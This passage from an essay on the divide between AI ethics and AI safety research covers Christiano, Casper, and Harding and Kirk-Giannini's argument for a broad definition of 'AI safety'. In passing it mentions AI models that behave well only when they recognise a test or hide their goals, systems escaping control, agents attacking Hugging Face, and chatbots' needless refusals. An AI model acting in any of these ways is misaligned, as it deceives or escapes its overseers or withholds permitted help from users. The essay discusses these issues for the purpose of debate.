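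Separation harms both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, so a safeguard against one harm can cause another. None of the 59 papers that combined the fields dealt with protecting models from deliberate attack, a standard subject in safety research. Across both fields, only six of the papers that engaged with the other field considered whether AI systems that are safe individually are also safe in large numbers. A year after the last of these papers, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face together.

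### Alignment and the manners of chatbots

People who worry about extinction disagree about how closely to associate their work with present systems. By the end of 2022, companies were using alignment techniques to stop chatbots from giving offensive answers. Christiano, who had helped develop some of those techniques, feared that users annoyed by a prim chatbot might decide that alignment meant making AI inoffensive, and turn against alignment altogether.

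He wanted people to keep the technical problem of alignment apart from the question of what a chatbot should be willing to say. He thought companies, customers and lawmakers should decide whether it writes erotica or gives opinions on elections. If researchers solved the technical problem, different companies could make different choices. As an alignment researcher, he thought it was his business to push for only one decision, which was not to release a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

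One reader compared the backlash Christiano described to the reaction against Stability AI, which had removed sexual images from the training data of its picture generator. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, and some annoyed users set out to train their own models. Another reader thought a backlash might be justified, because if only a few companies can afford to train the best models, a technique that makes AI obey its designers gives those companies great power over everyone else. Christiano expected competition and the law to limit this power, and said that people who feared it should oppose AI development directly instead of hoping that nobody would be able to control AI.

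The AI researcher Stephen Casper replied that existential safety is not separate from near-term applications. He argued that work on present systems gives safety researchers methods, legal precedents and allies. The hospital program shows how the methods could carry over to future systems. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients but trained it to predict cost. The program was therefore optimized for the wrong target, and researchers could measure the damage and test a repair. Alexander had made a similar point in 2021 in reply to Acemoglu, writing that research on how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might one day help people detect an AI that hides its goals.

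The legal argument is plausible too. An agency that has inspected hiring software for ten years will have trained staff, powers to demand records and some experience of companies that try to mislead it, all of which a new agency starting with superintelligence will lack. Working on present harms is a harder way to win allies, because AI ethics researchers will notice if safety researchers take up discrimination only as practice for something they consider more important.

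Christiano and Casper disagree less than they seem to. Christiano agreed that existing systems are useful for testing alignment methods, and he was particularly interested in training them to be honest. His argument was about what the word "alignment" should mean, while Casper was explaining what people who fear extinction should work on. One can agree with Casper that they should work on today's models, and with Christiano that a chatbot's silly refusal is little evidence about whether alignment is worth having.

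Present work can teach researchers only a limited amount about future problems. Auditing the hospital program, for example, would not have taught anyone how to deal with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. One of Alexander's readers had suggested solving today's problems first, arguing that this was bound to reveal something about later ones. Alexander partly agreed, but he wanted researchers to deliberately build small versions of future problems before those problems appeared in systems that "can poke back".

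### The name "AI safety"

The same disagreement affects what people call the field. To an outsider, "AI safety" sounds like it should cover a car that fails to detect a pedestrian or a program that denies someone medical care. Many people who use the phrase professionally mean something narrower, and researchers who study bias have found that governments and funders seeking AI safety experts are not looking for them.

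In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad meaning, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They note that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but don't follow it in practice. Wikipedia, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks.

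One of their arguments is that the narrow meaning separates related problems. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, since both were in the text it learned from. Most technical safety research uses existing models, and methods for understanding or correcting a model are much the same whatever the harm. If only work on future catastrophes counts as safety, two identical experiments could be classified differently because only one of the papers mentions superintelligence.

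Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that adopting the broad meaning would prevent more harm. They say a field that considers only catastrophes will pass over some projects that would have done more good. A field that ranks projects by how much harm each is likely to prevent would still put work on catastrophes first if that work were the most valuable, but they suspect it is not. They want the two kinds of research to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

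The comparison favours the broad field too easily, because it assumes that such a field would rank projects correctly. Funders and conference committees are better at recognising harms they can see and measure, so a broad field might neglect catastrophes just as the narrow one neglects discrimination. Specialisation is also useful, and cancer researchers can reasonably leave heart disease to others, although a general hospital should treat both. This suggests keeping the broad name and letting people specialise within it, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name.

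Companies could abuse either meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that a company might talk about distant catastrophes to appear responsible while resisting rules on the products it sells now. With the broad meaning, a company could count its filter for rude words as safety research and do nothing about systems that might escape its control. Some people who fear extinction have looked for a term that nobody could apply so broadly, such as "AGI safety" or Yudkowsky's half-serious "notkilleveryoneism".

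AI ethics researchers have their own reasons to reject the broad name. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that some questions about AI are not mainly about harm, including who has the right to exercise power through it and what justice requires for people wronged by its use. For example, a patient who was passed over because of the hospital program may want not only a better program, but also to know who decided to rank her by cost and to have a say in whether hospitals use such programs at all.

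Governments have meanwhile made the word "safety" less valuable to both sides. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though it would continue its work on dangerous capabilities. A few months later the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
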